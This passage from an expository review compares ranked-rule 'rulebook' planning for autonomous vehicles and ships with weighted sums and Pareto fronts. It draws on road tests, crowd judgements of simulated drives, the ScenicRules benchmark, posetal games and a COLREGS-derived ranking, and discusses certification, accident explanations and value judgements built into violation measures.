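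Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on a simulated car merging between two others at 15 m/s. Four points shaped its path, which gave eight parameters. The rules were, in order, to avoid collisions, not to make the car behind brake hard, to keep a three-second gap and to drive comfortably. The simulation included drivers who reacted late, weakly or not at all.

The starting path already met the collision threshold, so the algorithm moved to the braking rule after about 0.01 ms. It found a path within the braking threshold after 0.66 ms and reached its final choice within 22 ms. It stopped after an average of 50.3 ms and about 370 risk evaluations. These times exclude the risk evaluations, which would add about 370 ms if each took 1 ms. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network usually replaces the simulation, which would save time but add errors.

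Even if 255 splits were spread evenly over the original box, each of the four points could still lie anywhere in an area of 4.6 by 3.6 m. Finding a good path quickly is therefore much easier than proving that no better path exists.

The guarantee in this test also depends on an estimate of L. The algorithm needs a value at least as high as the true one, but Wongpiromsarn estimated it by taking the steepest change in violation between random pairs of paths and increasing it by a safety factor. Random pairs can miss a region where the risk changes suddenly, for example where merging slightly later leads to a collision. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm may discard a box that contains the best path and still report a small gap. A higher estimate is safer but makes the algorithm discard fewer boxes.

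The table compares the three approaches, including the tiered controller as a form of scalar utility because it minimises a single sum.

| Approach | Task | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar utility, shortest path | one plan | additive, non-negative costs on a graph | a lowest-cost plan |
| Scalar utility, tiered slacks | one plan | smooth constraints and predicted traffic | fixed physical limits, but no strict priority or firm deadline |
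| Pareto front, exact | all non-dominated plans | additive, non-negative costs on a graph | the complete front, which may be exponentially large |
| Pareto front, approximate | a representative set | few rules and a chosen error factor | every plan has a close substitute in the set |
| Preference order, shortest path | one plan | additive, non-negative violations and a total refinement | a plan that is non-dominated in the graph |
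| Preference order, all plans | all non-dominated plans | additive, non-negative violations on a graph | at most as many plans as the Pareto front, but possibly as many |
| Preference order, branch and bound | one plan | a total refinement, known Lipschitz constants and few parameters | a limit on the remaining gap for each rule |

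## Evidence from road tests, human judgements, benchmarks and law

Supporters of rulebooks claim that people can set, check and defend a ranking of rules more easily than a list of weights or a choice from a Pareto front. This is a claim about engineers, regulators and courts, so proofs about orders can't settle it. The evidence so far comes from a few demonstrations on a research car, a large collection of human judgements, a benchmark and a simulated application of maritime law. Wongpiromsarn, a co-author of the original rulebook paper, also worked on the human judgements and the benchmark.

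### The nuTonomy experiments

In 2019 Censi and colleagues tried different rulebooks on nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. In the emergency test described earlier, the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at up to 3.5 m/s², which was not enough to stop for two virtual vehicles about 12 m ahead. At first it swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane. When the engineers gave avoiding at-fault collisions priority over avoiding collisions caused by others, the car stayed in its own lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic.

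These two collisions may differ very little in speed. If the car has exactly 12 m and brakes as hard as it can, it hits the oncoming vehicle at about 4.1 m/s. If swerving gains it another half metre, it hits the other vehicle at about 3.8 m/s. A weighted sum that multiplied the speed of at-fault collisions by 1.2 would then also have kept the car in its lane. The two methods would choose differently only in other scenes. With that weight, the car would accept an at-fault collision at 3 m/s to avoid one at 4 m/s that someone else caused, which the ranking would never allow.

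The experiment shows that engineers can change the car's choice by changing one priority, but not that this is easier than changing one weight, because Censi and colleagues didn't compare their planner with one that used tuned weights. They were also demonstrating their own method, and they say in a footnote that the paper glosses over the extensive verification and validation that safety-critical rules need.

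Each test used at most four rules. The company's production software has about 15, and full coverage would take an estimated 200. A list of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs, too many for people to debate one by one. Censi and colleagues propose sorting the rules into a dozen priority groups, which have only 66 pairs, so the claim that people can manage a full rulebook depends on whether the groups make sense.

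### What drivers judged reasonable

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues tested a rulebook against human judgement. Most of them worked at Motional, nuTonomy's successor. They showed people pairs of simulated videos of a car driving through the same scene in two different ways, and asked which drive was more reasonable. The 65 raters each had more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and had passed a test with easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes, or about 24 per pair.

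| Share of raters who chose the more popular video | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 11% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 9% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 19% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 16% |
| over 90% | 763 | 45% |

Experts ranked 14 rules without seeing any of the answers. They put collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at the top, and the speed limit and lane keeping near the bottom. Their order ranked 1,564 of the pairs and matched the crowd's verdict on 78.9% of them, somewhat below the median rater's 84.1%.

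The order did not rank either drive above the other in the remaining 118 pairs. In most of these, the most important rule each drive broke was clearance to vehicles, on the left for one drive and on the right for the other. In the rest, neither drive broke any rule. Helou and colleagues call both kinds of pair incomparable, but under the definition of a rulebook, two fully compliant drives are equally good. If coin flips had decided all 118 pairs, the order would have matched the crowd on about 77% of all pairs.

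The study also comes closest to testing the experts' order against tuned weights. Its logistic regression model multiplies the difference between two drives on each rule by a learned weight and adds the results, in effect picking the drive with the lower weighted sum. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's accuracy as 79.1%. The experts' order scored 78.4% when a small decision tree filled its gaps. Both figures varied by more than two percentage points between test runs, so neither method clearly won. Logistic regression had the advantage of being trained on the crowd's answers about other scenes. A random forest, which is too complicated for people to read easily, reached 82.3%.

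### What the raters' disagreements imply

These results don't show that people have a complete ranking of the drives. Raters had to choose one video, so they couldn't answer that two drives were equally good or impossible to compare. Helou and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every drive one score and predicts more votes for the drive with the higher score. The scores would produce a total order even if majority preferences had formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

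With scalar utility, it is difficult to decide whose preferences to use. In about a fifth of the pairs, at least 30% of the raters disagreed with the majority. Fitting weights to the majority's answers ignores the minority's answers in those pairs, and the resulting weights don't show that the raters disagreed.

The split votes support showing people the alternatives, as advocates of the Pareto front recommend. But for 45% of the pairs, more than 90% of raters agreed. The average drive broke four rules, so probably many of those pairs involved a trade-off that the product order would leave unresolved. Recorded driving can help map such trade-offs. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, derives a surface of optimal trade-offs from real-world data, but someone still has to choose a point on that surface.

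In one pair of drives, the first came closer to vehicles on the right and the second came closer to vehicles on the left. The experts had not ranked the two rules covering these distances, yet 11 of 14 raters preferred the first drive. When a rulebook leaves two rules unranked, it can therefore mean that the experts chose not to decide, even where most drivers have an opinion.

The videos limit all these conclusions. They were set in sunny weather, with no traffic lights or bicycles, and the other road users didn't react to the car. Raters couldn't always tell from the images whether a collision had happened, so some may have disagreed with the order because they missed a violation of its most important rules.

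### Priorities that change with the situation

In February 2026, Chang and colleagues published ScenicRules, a benchmark that grades driving programs against a rulebook. They collected 19 rules from earlier work, including a formal model of safe driving, a study of passenger comfort and the work of Helou and colleagues. Each rule has a formula or objective and a score for how badly it is violated.

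There are more than 10³⁵ possible partial orders on 19 rules, so Chang and colleagues sort the rules into seven groups and let users rank the groups. Their baseline, which users can change, ranks safety-critical rules first, followed by road compliance, clearance to other road users, predictable behaviour, precautions, progress and comfort. An ambulance on duty may put progress above road compliance and drive against the traffic. In a crowded intersection, predictable behaviour may move up, because a hesitant car confuses other drivers. A car with weak brakes may need to rank precautions and clearance higher.

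The ambulance's order reverses some preferences of the ordinary order, so moving a group up in this way is not a refinement. A proof that a car follows the ordinary order therefore does not show that the ambulance follows its own. A regulator that wants such exceptions has to publish an order for each situation and state exactly when it applies.

The baseline order agreed with the crowd's verdicts on 80.9% of pairs. This test left out the progress and comfort rules, which the data couldn't test. Adjusting thresholds, such as the required clearance, raised agreement to 81.8%. Chang and colleagues then searched for the best order in each of the 92 scenes, always keeping safety-critical rules on top, and reached 86.0%. They conclude that human preferences depend on context.

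The last figure, 86.0%, is weaker evidence than it appears because it measures how well an order can fit known answers, not how well it predicts new ones. Each scene has about 18 pairs on average, and the four remaining groups can be ranked in 24 ways. Picking the best of those 24 orders can only raise the score on the pairs used to pick it, and 86.0% equals the highest agreement found by a brute-force search. The figure is therefore also an upper limit, since strict priority failed to reproduce 14% of the crowd's verdicts even with a different ranking of the groups for every scene.

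One scene, in which several pedestrians walk close to the car, suggests a reason. The baseline order ranks an evasive manoeuvre, such as a lane change, higher because it keeps more distance. Most raters wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the lack of clearance. The search therefore ranked predictable behaviour above clearance. It might be better to split the clearance rule by who caused the violation, as Censi and colleagues did with collisions.

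### How two planners did

Chang and colleagues tested two programs in simulation. One follows a given path with a standard feedback controller, and the other is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The tests covered 200 common scenes and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. A search program ran each scene 30 times, changing details such as speeds to look for violations.

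The benchmark calculates an error value for each run by adding the weights of all violated rules and scaling the sum so that breaking every rule gives 1. A rule with m rules below it has a weight of 2ᵐ, so one violated rule outweighs all the rules below it together, as with the earlier weights for rules that score only 0 or 1.

| Scenes | Path follower: runs with a violation | Path follower: mean error | Learned policy: runs with a violation | Learned policy: mean error |
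|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The path follower did better in ordinary traffic, and the learned policy did better in near-accidents, where its mean error was about half the path follower's or less. The percentages are not failure rates for normal driving, because the search targeted situations likely to cause violations and a run counts towards them even if the car breaks only a minor rule.

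Neither program used a rulebook to choose its movements. The benchmark shows that engineers can use a priority order to grade planners of any kind, but it does not show that planning with a priority order makes a car drive better. The grading uses a weighted sum and ignores how badly a car breaks each rule.

### When every vehicle has its own order

A planner's best choice often depends on what other vehicles do, and their owners may rank the rules differently. *Posetal Games* (2021) introduced a type of game for this situation, in which each player has a partially ordered set (poset) of measures. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can do strictly better by changing its own plan alone, so two incomparable plans can each be part of an equilibrium.

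Lercher and colleagues describe two robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor. In a version where both robots choose, each can drive straight on or move over, but moving over takes it outside its permitted area. Avoiding a collision ranks first, while keeping clearance and staying inside the area are incomparable. The table lists each robot's violations in the order collision, clearance, area.

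| Left robot | Right robot | Left robot's violations | Right robot's violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives on | drives on | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| moves over | drives on | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| drives on | moves over | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| moves over | moves over | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

If both robots drive on, either can prevent the collision by moving over, so this is not an equilibrium. The other three combinations are equilibria. For example, if the right robot moves over, the left one can either drive on with too little clearance or move over and leave its area, and neither result is better than the other.

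If the left robot's owner now ranks clearance above staying inside the area, the left robot will move over whenever the right one does, which removes the third combination. If the right robot's owner ranks the two the other way round, the fourth disappears too. In the one equilibrium that remains, the left robot leaves its area and still doesn't get the clearance its owner cares about. Added priorities never create an equilibrium, but they can shift the burden from one player to another.

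They can also remove every equilibrium. *Posetal Games* gives two conditions on the players' preferences that guarantee at least one equilibrium when each player has finitely many plans. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (2024) studies two players with ranked temporal goals and proves that equilibria exist whether the players' preferences are aligned, partly aligned or opposed. When they are partly aligned, the equilibria also depend on whether the players need each other's cooperation.

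### Deriving the order from maritime law

In October 2026 Lercher and colleagues showed how to derive such a game from a legal text. Their example is the COLREGS, which an international safety code adopted in 2026 requires autonomous ships to follow. The method has four steps:

1. Write each legal duty as a temporal logic formula about two vessels, and turn its margin into a violation score that is 0 for every compliant course.
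2. Label each score with the legal concern it belongs to: collision, giving way or keeping course and speed.
3. Rank the concerns once, for all encounters. Collision comes first, and the two duties are incomparable.
4. In a given encounter, calculate the scores for every pair of vessels and give each score the rank of its concern.

Regulators rank three concerns instead of writing a new preference order for every group of vessels. In an encounter between three vessels, each has two collision scores ranked above four duty scores.

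The law doesn't favour one vessel over another, so Lercher and colleagues leave collisions with different vessels incomparable. As a result, hitting one ship at 10 m/s is incomparable with hitting another at 1 m/s, although almost anyone would choose the gentler collision. Combining the collision scores into one rule would fix this, but someone would have to choose how to combine them.

In a simulated encounter of three power-driven ships, each with 41 possible courses, 102 combinations of courses were equilibria under the law alone. When each ship also preferred a short route to its goal, but ranked this below the law, 17 were left. The number fell to 11 when one ship ranked giving way above keeping course, and to 6 when another also ranked keeping course above giving way. In a version with a fishing vessel, changing the law to rank duties by vessel type reduced the legal equilibria from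 92 to 50, removing the 42 in which a power-driven ship failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

The ships can find an equilibrium without revealing their private aims. Each ship lists the combinations of plans that would be equilibria if the others cared only about the law, and the combinations that appear on every list are exactly the true equilibria. This works because each ship judges its own plans correctly, and its ignorance of the others' aims can only add combinations to its list.

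If several equilibria remain, the ships must all pick the same one. Lercher and colleagues choose the one with the lowest total collision score, then the lowest total violation of the two duties, after dividing violations of each duty by that duty's typical violation. All vessels count equally. The last step therefore uses exchange rates again, and in one encounter these led to an equilibrium in which two ships broke their duty to keep course while every ship fulfilled its duty to give way.

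### What certification would need

To certify an automated vehicle, an independent body needs evidence that links the vehicle's behaviour to its requirements, which engineers call traceability. For a traffic law, this evidence links the legal text to a rule with a measure and a threshold, then to the rule's priority, the planner's code and the record of a particular drive. An inspector should be able to follow these links in both directions. Helou and colleagues quote advice from the US road safety regulator that developers should document how they assess and test abilities such as obeying traffic laws.

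Because a priority order is written down, lawyers can compare it with the legal text and dispute any differences. Lercher and colleagues rank avoiding collisions first, and can cite the COLREGS rule that allows ships to depart from the other rules "to avoid immediate danger". But their ranking goes further than that rule. It permits a ship to break a duty now because of a collision predicted for much later, which may not count as immediate danger.

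The method also exposes contradictory amendments. Suppose the law ranks avoiding collisions above giving way, and new rules rank giving way above keeping course and keeping course above avoiding collisions. These priorities form a cycle, which a program can find and show to the regulator. Engineers who use weights can detect the same contradiction by writing each priority as an inequality. But to prove that a weight preserves a strict legal priority, they must also put a limit on the less important violations.

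Traceability doesn't cover dangers that arise when everything works as designed. For example, a working camera may still fail to recognise a person lying on the road. The international standard ISO 21448 addresses such cases as "safety of the intended functionality". Under this standard, developers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A priority order can't help if the person goes undetected, because every plan then has a harm score of 0.

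It can help engineers to search for these conditions and decide which failures to fix first. For scenes with two other vehicles and a pedestrian, Chang and colleagues counted 3,232 combinations of manoeuvres and positions and selected 100 of them. Each remaining combination differs from at least one selected combination in at most two of seven features. The features describe only where the road users are and what they do, so good coverage of these combinations meets only part of what the standard requires, which also includes conditions such as fog, low sun and worn lane markings.

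### Explaining a decision after an accident

Suppose the overtaking car takes trajectory b, which passes too close to the obstacle, and an accident follows. With the first set of weights from the earlier example, the penalties for clearance and lane crossing cancel out, so the full explanation is that b was a metre shorter than c. With a rulebook that puts lane keeping first, the explanation is that the car had to either cross the line or pass too close, and its makers had ranked staying in the lane higher.

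Both explanations are exact, and an expert could check either one against the car's records. The second is easier to debate in court because it is a policy stated in words. It also stays short in complicated cases. If two plans differ on eight rules, an explanation based on weights has to include all eight differences and their weights, while one based on a total order has to include only the most important of the eight rules.

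However, changing how a rulebook is implemented can change the reason its makers would give for a car's choice, even when the choice stays the same. Chang and colleagues changed how their program decides whether another vehicle is in front of the car or to its left or right, using the direction the car was facing instead of its future path. The preferred drive changed in only 23 of the 1,682 pairs, but the rule that decided the comparison changed in 251.

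An incomplete order also explains less than a complete one. It can show that b was acceptable, but not why the car chose b over c. The reason is either the manufacturer's refinement or the sequence in which the planner found the two plans.

Lercher and colleagues offer a more formal check, in which a violation counts as forced if the ship had courses that would have obeyed the rule, but no course that improved on the violation without doing worse on a rule of higher or incomparable priority. Every violation in the chosen equilibria of their seven encounters was forced. This result depends on the courses in the program's list. In the three-ship encounter, each ship had only two alternatives that would have fulfilled its duty to keep course, and both made its failure to give way worse. A longer list might have contained a third alternative that fulfilled the duty.

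The check also becomes more lenient as the law ranks fewer rules. If the law ranks none, every violation by a Pareto-optimal plan is forced or unavoidable, because improving compliance with one rule worsens compliance with another. A planner with positive weights always picks a Pareto-optimal plan, so it would also pass.

The same check can identify ships that ignore the law. Lercher and colleagues tested it on four cases in which one ship sailed straight to its goal at full speed. The check identified that ship in three cases, although they claim in their abstract that it succeeded in all tested cases. In the fourth, the law required the ship to keep its course and speed, so its behaviour was legal.

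An inspector can run these checks on any recorded plan, whatever program produced it. A manufacturer could therefore plan with weights, and a court could judge the result by a published ranking of rules. This weakens the argument that cars must plan with rulebooks, but it strengthens the case for regulators to write their requirements as rulebooks. We don't yet know whether judges or investigators would reach better decisions with ranked rules than with weights. Helou and colleagues call their rulebook highly interpretable because of its structure, but they didn't test how well people understood its decisions.

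### Value judgements inside the measures

Critics can object that a short public ranking, such as one that says "harm to people comes first", draws attention away from the formulas underneath it. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body, which at a given speed is proportional to the person's mass. An impact that throws a 20 kg child forward at 10 m/s transfers 1,000 joules, and one that moves an 80 kg adult at 5.1 m/s transfers 1,040. If this measure were at the top of the rulebook, a car choosing between these impacts would hit the child, at almost twice the speed, rather than the adult.

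Smaller choices in how rules are defined also matter. Chang and colleagues originally required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When they checked only the centre of the car, the preferred drive changed in 69 pairs and agreement with the crowd fell from 81.0% to 79.0%. Scoring clearance by the sum of all violations instead of the largest one changed only six preferences. Engineers can't tell in advance which definitions will affect the results, so they have to test them.

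All three approaches share this problem, since weighted sums and Pareto fronts start from the same scores. It is worse under strict priority when the badly chosen measure is at the top of the order, because it can override every other rule. In a weighted sum, the other terms can sometimes outweigh the mistake. People who debate a ranking should therefore see what the car would do in cases like the one with the child and the adult.
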